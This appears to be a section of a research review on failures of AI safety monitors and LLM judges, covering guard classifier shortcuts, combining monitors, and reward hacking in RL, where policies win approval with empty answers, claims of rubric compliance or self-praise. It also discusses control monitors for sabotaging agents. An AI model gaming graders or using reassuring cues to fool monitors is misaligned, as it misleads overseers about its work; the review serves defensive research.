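### Why a second monitor added little

To test whether a second monitor would catch what the first one missed, Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it. With the thresholds unchanged, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and with its threshold set to flag the same share, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

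When Karne tightened the thresholds to hold each pair of monitors to 1%, no pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 163, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Karne also tried averaging two monitors' rankings instead of accepting a flag from either one. This helped only WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which then missed 133.

Karne's explanation is that the monitors miss the same kinds of request, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss more requests together than independent errors would predict. But with independent errors, the best pair would still have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, so shared errors account for about 14 of the pair's 163 misses. The pair's disappointing result comes mostly from the stricter thresholds that two monitors need when they share one allowance of false positives.

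Shared errors matter more in Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which tested monitors on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would miss 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone and 1.3% together with a judge, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers:

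equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

This gives about 1.3 layers for the two judges and 2.1 for the rules with a judge. The formula counts cases that every monitor misses, which is the relevant number when one flag is enough to stop an action. Kohli's formula for panels of judges counts independent votes instead.

A monitor's accuracy didn't predict how much it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. Yang can't tell whether the judges rely on the same cues or some cases are hard for any judge. Difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on how it is measured. The rules are also nearly independent only when there is no attacker, who could learn the rules and avoid them. Even without an attacker,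 the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in areas they weren't written for.

In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) favours getting a better monitor over adding a second one. In tests of 24 monitors on sabotaged code, combining monitors helped less as the monitors improved, and panels chosen for low correlation never beat the single best monitor on new data.

### Changing the verdict without changing the text

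Karne then tested whether bluntness itself affects a guard's verdict by altering activations inside Qwen3Guard. For half of the requests, Karne computed the average difference between the guard's activations on the blunt and indirect versions. This difference gives a direction in which activations move as wording becomes blunter. Karne took the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered and added a multiple α of the difference to the guard's activations on them, without changing the text.

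| Direction added | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntness | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Bluntness, with the harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Bluntness, computed from harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random, same size | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The table shows the share of requests the guard flagged. The random direction had almost no effect, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the change. Blunt versions of harmful requests also look more harmful to the guard, so the bluntness direction might really be a harm direction. To test this, Karne removed the part that pointed along the guard's own harm direction, and separately recomputed the bluntness direction from 450 harmless prompts rewritten at the three levels. At full strength, both versions still led the guard to flag at least 85% of the requests.

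Karne describes this result as consistent with the others, not as proof. The test covered one guard and one kind of intervention, and removing a single harm direction can't rule out information about harm elsewhere in the activations. It also altered activations only for harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether added bluntness would make the guard flag a harmless request or only strengthens existing signs of harm.

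### Training data that teaches a shortcut

Karne next fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several data mixtures, using 450 of the requests for training and 197 for testing. Every mixture had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and after each run Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Most runs differ in one component of the mixture, so comparing them shows how that component affected the guard.

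| Harmful training examples | Harmless training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with harm words flagged | Recall on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Original wording | Ordinary | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Original wording | Ordinary, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
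| Three wordings | Ordinary | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Three wordings | Three wordings, plus harm words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on all three wordings of the harmful requests raised recall from 24% to 98%. But the guard then flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, compared with 0.7% in their original wording. Indirect wording had appeared only in harmful training examples, so the guard had learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Rewriting the harmless training examples in the same three ways cut these false positives to 1.1% and left recall at 89%. When Karne loosened the original guard's threshold to a false positive rate of 10%, it still caught only 68% of the same requests.

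When Karne rewrote only the harmful examples, a language model had written most of the harmful text and people had written the harmless text, so the guard could have learned to recognise the rewriting model's style as well as indirectness. Rewriting the harmless examples too removes both shortcuts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Recall on the 24 other benchmarks rose by 20 points with the harmful rewrites, which suggests that the guard learned more than that model's style.

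The source of the data can also affect the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, Karne took the harmless training examples from a different collection than the prompts used to set the threshold. Every fine-tuned guard then needed a threshold above 0.99, and the one trained on original wording did worse than the guard before fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the guards had partly learned to recognise the collection.

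A standard way to reduce false positives is to train on hard negatives, safe examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that models often refuse. When the harmful examples had their original wording, this cut the guard's recall from 42% to 4%, and the guard caught none of the benchmark requests that used persuasion. OR-Bench prompts discuss dangerous subjects indirectly and are always labeled safe, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

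The two-sided rewrites only partly protected the guard. With them, adding OR-Bench left recall on indirect requests at 91%, because the training data included harmful examples in indirect wording, which countered the association between that wording and safety. But recall on requests that used persuasion fell from 36% to 4%, because the harmful rewrites contained little persuasion and so did less to counter the same association there.

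Karne concludes from these runs that a style that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut. The first steps gave similar results for Llama Guard 3. Harmful rewrites raised its recall from 5% to 99% but led it to flag 38% of indirect harmless prompts. Harmless rewrites cut that share to 1.3%, with recall at 90%.

The rule also fits the apologies in policies' answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in a popular guard training set are labeled "unharmful". Inserting a refusal reversed the correct verdict on 16% to 38% of harmful answers for three guards trained on this set or a similar one, compared with about 5% for two guards whose training data had more varied safe answers. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

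### Counterfactually augmented data

Two-sided rewriting comes from a method that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid people to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In the original reviews, the word "romantic" tended to appear in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones. The editors left the genre alone, so when the original and edited reviews were combined, each genre appeared in both positive and negative reviews and no longer predicted the opinion.

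A network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones. A network trained only on edited reviews classified 89.1% of edited reviews correctly but only 62.5% of originals. Training on both raised accuracy to about 82% on originals and 92% on edited reviews. On original reviews, models trained on the combined data often scored no more than about three points lower than models trained on the same amount of unedited data. Each edit took about five minutes, and the whole project, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778.

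*Competency Problems* (2021) states the underlying condition formally. For any single feature xᵢ and label y, the data should satisfy

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

When training data has two labels, knowing one feature of an example should leave each label equally likely. In Karne's training data, almost all indirectly worded requests were harmful when only the harmful requests had rewrites, and half were harmful when both harmful and harmless requests had them.

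Karne achieves this balance by changing a request's style while keeping its label, so someone has to decide which style to vary. Kaushik and colleagues instead change the label and leave everything else the same, so nobody has to identify the shortcut. A guard's developer could use their method by editing harmful requests, whatever their style, just enough to make them harmless.

That approach has a weakness, because the edits have to cover every feature that matters. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove for a simple linear model that a genuine feature looks just like a shortcut if editors never change it. For example, if editors always made a request harmless by changing its target, a guard might start to ignore the method the user asks about. Joshi and He saw this effect when they trained models to judge whether one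 sentence follows from another. A model trained on edits that only inserted words was right on 79% of test pairs with inserted words but 68% of pairs with replaced words. A model trained on the same amount of ordinary data was right on 75% of the pairs with replaced words.

Evidence is mixed on whether the method helps with new kinds of data. Kaushik and colleagues' models, trained on film reviews, usually did better than models trained on ordinary data when tested on product reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets. But *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that, for sentence pairs, edited data had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data and sometimes made models less robust.

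### Unknown styles and harmful words

Karne suggests that operators rewrite both harmful and harmless requests to match the levels of directness in their own traffic. Like group-robust training, this targets only the styles that someone has thought to vary, though some of the benefit spread to other styles. Rewriting both kinds of request raised recall on requests that used persuasion from 8% to 36%, while rewriting only the harmful ones raised it to 58%.

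Balancing each style separately can also leave combinations of styles unbalanced. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out that a model able to exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of words. In a training set, violent words and blunt wording might each appear equally often in harmful and harmless examples, but appear together only in harmful ones.

The main remaining problem in Karne's study was false positives on harmless prompts that contain words such as "kill". On 250 such prompts, the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 13.7% after fine-tuning on the harmful requests in their original wording. The rewrites therefore didn't cause the problem. The harmful examples contained such words and the ordinary harmless ones rarely did, so the guard learned to use the words as a shortcut for detecting harm.

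Edited data can strengthen this kind of shortcut. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained detectors of sexism on posts that people had edited to remove the sexism. For one detector, false positives on harmless posts with gendered words rose from 16% to 37%. Some edits had removed the sexism by changing the gendered words, which probably tied those words more closely to the "sexist" label. The share of sexist posts that the detector missed also fell from 64% to 33%, so some of the increase in false positives may only reflect the detector flagging more posts overall. Mixing different kinds of edits reduced the bias.

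To fix this, Karne added 450 safe requests containing harm words, each in all three wordings, so that the words appeared under the "safe" label at every level of directness. Karne also added a penalty for scoring harmless examples differently from the original guard. The two changes cut false positives on the 250 prompts from 9.4% to 4.8%, or from about 23 to 12, but recall on requests that used persuasion fell from 36% to 23%.

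The training data still had to include ordinary examples. When the only harmless examples were safe requests containing harm words, the guard gave about a tenth of ordinary prompts a harm score close to 1. The threshold then had to rise to 0.9995, and recall on answered indirect requests fell to 40%.

A developer can look for such words in the harmful training data. To stop chat models from refusing safe requests, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the expressions that trigger refusals from harmful examples and generates harmless examples around them. In one comparison, this led to far fewer wrongful refusals than generic harmless data did, and it also improved safety on harmful prompts. But because the method searches harmful examples, it can find only triggers that raise suspicion. It would miss a reassuring style that is rare in those examples, as indirect wording was in Karne's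 originals.

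## Graders whose approval was won by empty or self-praising answers

In the cases so far, researchers, spammers or users supplied the reassuring cue. A policy can also learn to produce one during training, when a judge's verdicts serve as its reward. This has happened in several experiments, all of which can be explained without assuming that the policy planned to deceive the judge.

### How a grade becomes a habit

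In reinforcement learning, a policy answers a question several times, a judge grades the answers, and training makes the better-graded answers more likely. Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (grade − mean grade of the group) / standard deviation of the group's grades

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. An answer's advantage is its grade minus the group's mean grade, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a hard question. Seven are genuine attempts that fail, which the judge grades 0, and one is empty, which the judge wrongly grades 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the empty answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If the question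 were easy, and six of the other seven answers were correct, the empty answer would have an advantage of only 0.35. This kind of mistake therefore has the most influence on questions that the policy can't solve.

After this update, the policy writes empty answers slightly more often, so the judge has more chances to reward them. Empty answers can keep becoming more common in this way until they displace real ones. This can happen even if the policy doesn't know that a judge exists.

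### A policy that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run with 30,000 questions in which the policy won the judge's approval with empty answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The judge saw each question with the policy's answer and a reference answer, and only had to decide whether the two answers agreed. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of its answers were the same two-word introduction to a solution, with no solution after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's answers.

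*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in graders used for training, lists a similar experiment in which only five of ten runs collapsed. In that experiment, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were completely empty.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content: a blank space, punctuation marks and the opening words of a solution in four languages. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of these responses that the judge accepted, averaged over five sets of questions. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set. Accuracy comes from VerifyBench, a separate test with ordinary answers.

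| Judge | False positive rate | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

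Qwen2.5-72B was right about 94% of ordinary answers and wrong about two thirds of the empty ones.

The larger Qwen2.5 judges, with 32 or 72 billion parameters, accepted more empty answers than those with 7 or 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge may solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the answer it should be grading. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder maths, which fits this explanation. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question isn't a general fix, because on these questions the judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

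More deliberation did not reliably help either. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall false-approval rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Results also varied by subject. The larger judge's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on a mixed set of subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on arithmetic. Because the test combined reasoning with voting, we can't tell which caused the increases.

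### Truncated answers as counterexamples

The most effective fix was to train the judge on examples of the problem. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer each one step by step, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task and introduces a solution without giving it. They labelled all 20,000 fragments as wrong, added them to the original data and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the result.

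The new judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, although none of the ten test responses appeared in its training data. It had also learned to reject bare punctuation, which doesn't resemble the truncated sentences it was trained on. But these fragments account for only a small part of the improvement over untrained Qwen2.5-7B, because training on the original 160,000 answers alone cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the fragments removed most of what was left and helped mainly in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on the same mixture did slightly worse, at 0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst.

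The judge remained about as accurate after the addition of 20,000 examples with the same label, which risked making it reject answers too often. Its accuracy fell by half a point on VerifyBench and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version of the test. Its agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.90 with the fragments and 0.91 without them.

These tests used fixed responses, which are easier for a judge to grade correctly than those of a policy that keeps changing. They show that the repaired judge resists the known empty answers and others like them, but a policy trained against it could still find something else that wins its approval.

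### Which weakness a policy finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, but training can reward only what the policy happens to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. For each pattern, they multiply three numbers to get what they call its exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

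In a run with 256 answers per step, if 2% of the answers show pattern A and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, A is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. If 0.5% show pattern B and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, B is rewarded about 1.2 times. The policy should exploit A first, even though the judge is worse at rejecting B.

To test the formula, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a small policy to produce 14 kinds of empty answer at different rates, then trained it against seven judges. The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In six more runs, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that the prediction based on exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions. The exposure-based prediction was correct every time. The policy exploited patterns only on hard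 questions, as expected from the advantage formula.

A judge's accuracy was again a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard questions. The model it was fine-tuned from graded 93.3% correctly, and the policy exploited that model in one run of three. Some judges did resist the patterns. xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of questions, and a Qwen judge from 2026 accepted essentially only one of the 14.

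An insertion test measures how often a judge accepts a cue, which is only one factor in the formula. A developer who plans to train against the judge should also sample the starting policy and count how often it produces the cue. That frequency may explain why solution openings became dominant in Zhao and colleagues' run. A policy already begins many ordinary solutions with them, so it only has to stop early to produce one by itself.

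Blocking a known pattern may not be enough. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern, as a developer might after discovering it, and each time the policy exploited a different one. A patch can still work when the policy can exploit fewer weaknesses. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until it overwhelmed the judge, which then approved them. Adding a check on style stopped this in later experiments.

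### Answers that certified themselves

Zhao and colleagues studied phrases that open a solution and suggested that others study phrases that end one, such as claims to have verified it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a policy that had learned to make such claims instead of answering.

Researchers trained policies on open-ended science questions. Since these have no single correct answer, each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge, Qwen3-32B, marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

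Two of the runs differed in how the policy prepared for reinforcement learning. In one, the policy imitated complete answers written by a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In the other, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, and the teacher could again see the rubric. Both policies then trained against the same judge for 600 steps.

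| At step 600 | After imitation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged by a phrase filter | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Score from the training judge | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Score after regrading the flagged answers | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The filter looked for mentions of the rubric and for statements about an answer's own correctness, structure or length. For the regrading, Wang and colleagues used the same judge but told it to give no credit for such claims alone. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The policy that had begun with imitation described a derivation, called it factual and clearly labelled, and said that it met the rubric. That answer received full marks. The other policy wrote out formulas and received 0.648.

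The second policy's stable score is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 1.7% of its answers were regraded. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so regrading could lower the average by at most 0.017, however bad those answers were. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having GPT-4o-mini regrade every answer to a set of held-out questions. Policies prepared by distillation still scored higher, at 0.735 to 0.682 for a smaller model and 0.829 to 0.815 for a larger one. These gaps are much narrower than at step 600, so not every policy that began with imitation failed so badly.

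By step 600, the judge had also become much less able to correct the first policy. For 41.2% of questions, it gave full marks to all eight answers in the group. When every grade is the same, no answer has an advantage, so the rubric does not train the policy to produce real content.

### Where the claims came from

The starting checkpoint, the version of the policy at the start of reinforcement learning, probably mattered because it determined how often the policy first made these claims. Wang and colleagues had told the teacher to maximise its rubric score without mentioning the rubric. They suggest that the teacher's answers mixed real content with claims about their own quality, that the policy copied both, and that the judge then rewarded the claims. This fits the exposure formula, since imitation would have raised the share of answers that contained such claims. Distillation may have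 passed on fewer of them because it doesn't train the policy to reproduce the teacher's whole answers.

A further run suggests that cleaner instructions aren't sufficient. The teacher was told to write a complete answer, with no mention of maximising a score. The policy that imitated it learned a different way to score well, writing outlines that listed what a good answer should explain without explaining it. After 896 steps, a filter for such outlines flagged 42.6% of its answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some flagged answers were legitimate practical advice, so 42.6% is an upper estimate. The judge had the same weakness in both runs, giving credit when an answer named the required content.

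In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), one policy trained on a rubric-based reward ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these endings included a claim that the answer followed the instructions. The untrained policy produced 10 such endings and one such claim. The additions broke instructions that the trained policy might otherwise have followed. Ignoring the first line, the last line and the formatting restored 12 points of its accuracy. But a policy trained on another rubric-based reward made only one claim of compliance, so these rewards don't always have this effect.

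*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, provides evidence about cause because the researchers built the weakness into the judge themselves. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They tested four features on two sets of tasks, and the policy learned to exploit six of the eight bonuses. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit a bonus for certain words around step 116, but one for self-praise only around step 478. A short trial run could therefore miss the problem. Early in training, answers with self-praise had been less likely than others to do the task well, so the ordinary part of the reward discouraged it. After the policy learned to praise itself, it scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following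 test, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus.

### Graders that must quote their evidence

A judge that gives credit for claims has to be made to look for the content itself. *OPD Before RL* regraded answers with a judge that had to quote the text satisfying each criterion about content. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

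For the first policy, 3,082 of 4,096 answers went through this process. The judge's new verdicts lowered the average from 0.830 to 0.422, and the check on quotations lowered it further to 0.404. So the new prompt accounted for about 96% of the drop. The prompt contained both the instruction to ignore claims and the requirement to quote, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Even when a script checks the quotations, the judge still has to decide whether the quoted words supply the required content or only mention it. A script that looks only for an exact match would accept "the full derivation is given above" as evidence, because that sentence appears in the answer. Some criteria, such as concision, have no single passage to quote, so the version for GPT-4o-mini let the judge cite the whole response for them. A quoted passage can also be wrong, so quoting protects more against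 missing content than against false content.

During training, Qwen3-32B returned only a list of true or false verdicts. Requiring the judge to quote evidence for every criterion of every answer would make its output longer and more expensive, and the study used quotations to evaluate policies rather than to reward them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* gives some support for using evidence in training as well. Policies trained with its evidence-based judges each made at most two claims of compliance in 541 answers, compared with 56 for the self-certifying policy.

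### Comparing the training judge with a stronger one

A phrase filter finds only the habits someone expected. A more general check is to have a stronger judge grade a sample of answers during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps, using questions from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, was the stronger judge.

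On medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, widening the gap between them from 29 to 44 points. In a run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak, but the training judge's score did not show that the answers were getting worse.

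The change in the gap between the judges' scores matters more than the gap's size. A stricter judge may always give lower scores, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The test can still be wrong, because the stronger judge may make new errors as the policy's style changes.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May, measured the problem criterion by criterion. They compared the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated

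exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%. The measure counts only new credits, to separate what training is currently teaching the policy from errors the judge made from the start.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
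|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the policy was mostly learning to give answers that the judge mistakenly approved. The stronger training judge kept the rate of mistaken approvals lower and steady but didn't bring it to zero. Each setting had only one run, though policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weaker judge on medical questions.

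These figures include every kind of judging error, not just those caused by reassuring cues. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion, in 35% the judge treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% the judge accepted a related idea or topic instead of the required one. A developer can therefore take a growing gap between judges as a sign that something is wrong, but would still need to read the disputed answers to find out whether a cue is responsible.

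A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and compute

Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same with the rubric

Δ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. In four runs, Δ followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, while the training judge's score always peaked at or near the end. Developers could therefore stop training when Δ stops rising. But Δ compares the policy only with itself, so a policy that wrote the same empty claims with and without the rubric would also have a Δ close to zero. Δ therefore can't replace occasional checks by a stronger judge.

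### Changing the criteria at every step

Yang and colleagues also tried to make shortcuts less rewarding. Rubric Dropout ignores a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a question, so their grades stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only when that criterion counts, while an answer that is better in many ways does well under almost any selection.

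The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over steps 400 to 600. Overclaiming is the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: stronger judge's score | Medical: overclaiming | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
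| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The method needs no extra calls to the judge and barely changed the reward on the training questions, but it only slowed the decline. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, compared with 21.5 points when none were. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a worse score than dropping none.

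The two-point medical gain in the table is also smaller than the variation between runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated a run of a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with half the criteria dropped, the two scores differed by 3.1 points (23.1% and 26.2%). The seven-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance, though it too comes from single runs.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%. In the runs that Yang and colleagues compared, grouping added 0.8 to 2.8 points to the stronger judge's score.

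Dropping criteria from the rubric offers little protection against answers that claim to meet all of it. If the judge accepts that claim as evidence for every criterion, the policy is rewarded whichever criteria remain. Preventing this requires a judge that checks for evidence beyond the claim itself.

Neither repair helps if the rubric leaves something out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger training judge, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so adding material usually raised the score. Two judges who apply the same rubric can agree completely and still miss these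 problems, so an occasional comparison without the rubric is useful.

Developers can look for omissions in a rubric before training with it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have one model write poor answers that would get full marks and another revise the rubric until they no longer do. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics.

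### Monitors that took no part in training

All these policies learned their habits from the judge that rewarded them. So a policy seems to have had no such pressure to learn which cues reassure a monitor whose verdicts never affected its training. An operator could then train with one judge and keep another for deployment.

Lyu and colleagues' controls support part of this argument. Without the fine-tuning that planted empty answers, their policy produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples, even when trained against a judge that would have rewarded them. Behaviour this rare is unlikely to appear in deployment by accident. But apologies and reports of completed checks are common in ordinary model output, so a policy may use them often even if no monitor has rewarded them.

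The argument is also weaker if the two judges share a weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a policy based on Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. In one run, the share of answers it approved rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 24%. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-4B, a different model that had played no part in the training, rose from 34.5% to 61.7%. A second run gave almost the same result. In a third, neither the policy's approval of its own answers nor Qwen3-4B's acceptance of wrong ones rose.

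Changing the kind of check made more difference than changing the model. When Qwen3-4B solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and then compared the results, it accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers, and training didn't increase that share. An open-ended task or a safety decision may have no independent solution to compare against.

A monitor can also influence training without supplying a reward. If a developer discards the outputs that the monitor flags and fine-tunes the policy on the rest, the policy learns from outputs in which cues that reassure the monitor are more common. Choosing the version of a policy that the monitor flags least has a similar effect. The experience with imitated answers in *OPD Before RL* suggests that even a modest habit learned this way could grow if a later judge rewards it.

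None of these experiments tested whether a habit learned from a quality grader later misleads a safety monitor. An operator can check this by counting how often a cue appears in the policy's ordinary outputs before and after training, then running an insertion test on the deployment monitor for any cue that became more common. The count needs only a phrase filter and can reveal a habit even when the operator doesn't know which grader rewarded it.

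## Monitors that read an agent's transcript or a model's activations

A policy that learns a reassuring habit from a grader will repeat it in work that other monitors check. This matters most in AI control, which aims to keep AI use safe even if a policy works against its overseers. Control monitors usually read either an agent's transcript, which records its messages, commands and their results, or the activations of the model that runs the agent. Most published studies of these monitors measure shortcuts other than reassuring cues, and only a few vary what an agent claims about its own work.

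### Training on a neighbouring kind of harm

Developers have few real transcripts of agents sabotaging their work, so a monitor may have to learn from more plentiful examples of something else. To test how well this works, Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models on about 50,000 artificial conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They then tested the models on transcripts of coding agents. Some agents had done only what the user asked, while others had also taken a dangerous action that nobody requested. They prompted the models to look for differences between what the user requested, what the agent did and what the agent reported.

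The monitor output a single token, 1 for "matches the description" or 0 for "does not", and its score came from the probabilities of the two tokens, as in Ferrao and Kumar's monitors.

Training on cyberattack examples produced 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts did. If training on transcripts raised AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, for example, training on cyberattacks alone would raise it to 0.875. Cyberattack examples also helped when some agent transcripts were available for training, even when the examples outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1.

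The benefit extended to tasks that the training hadn't covered. Training Qwen3-8B on one-token verdicts about cyberattacks raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned before answering. Some monitoring systems also use summaries to shorten long transcripts, and a summary can be falsely reassuring, for instance if it describes an unrequested change to a security policy as routine. After the training, the model's summaries mentioned dangerous actions about as often as before, but more often described them as suspicious.

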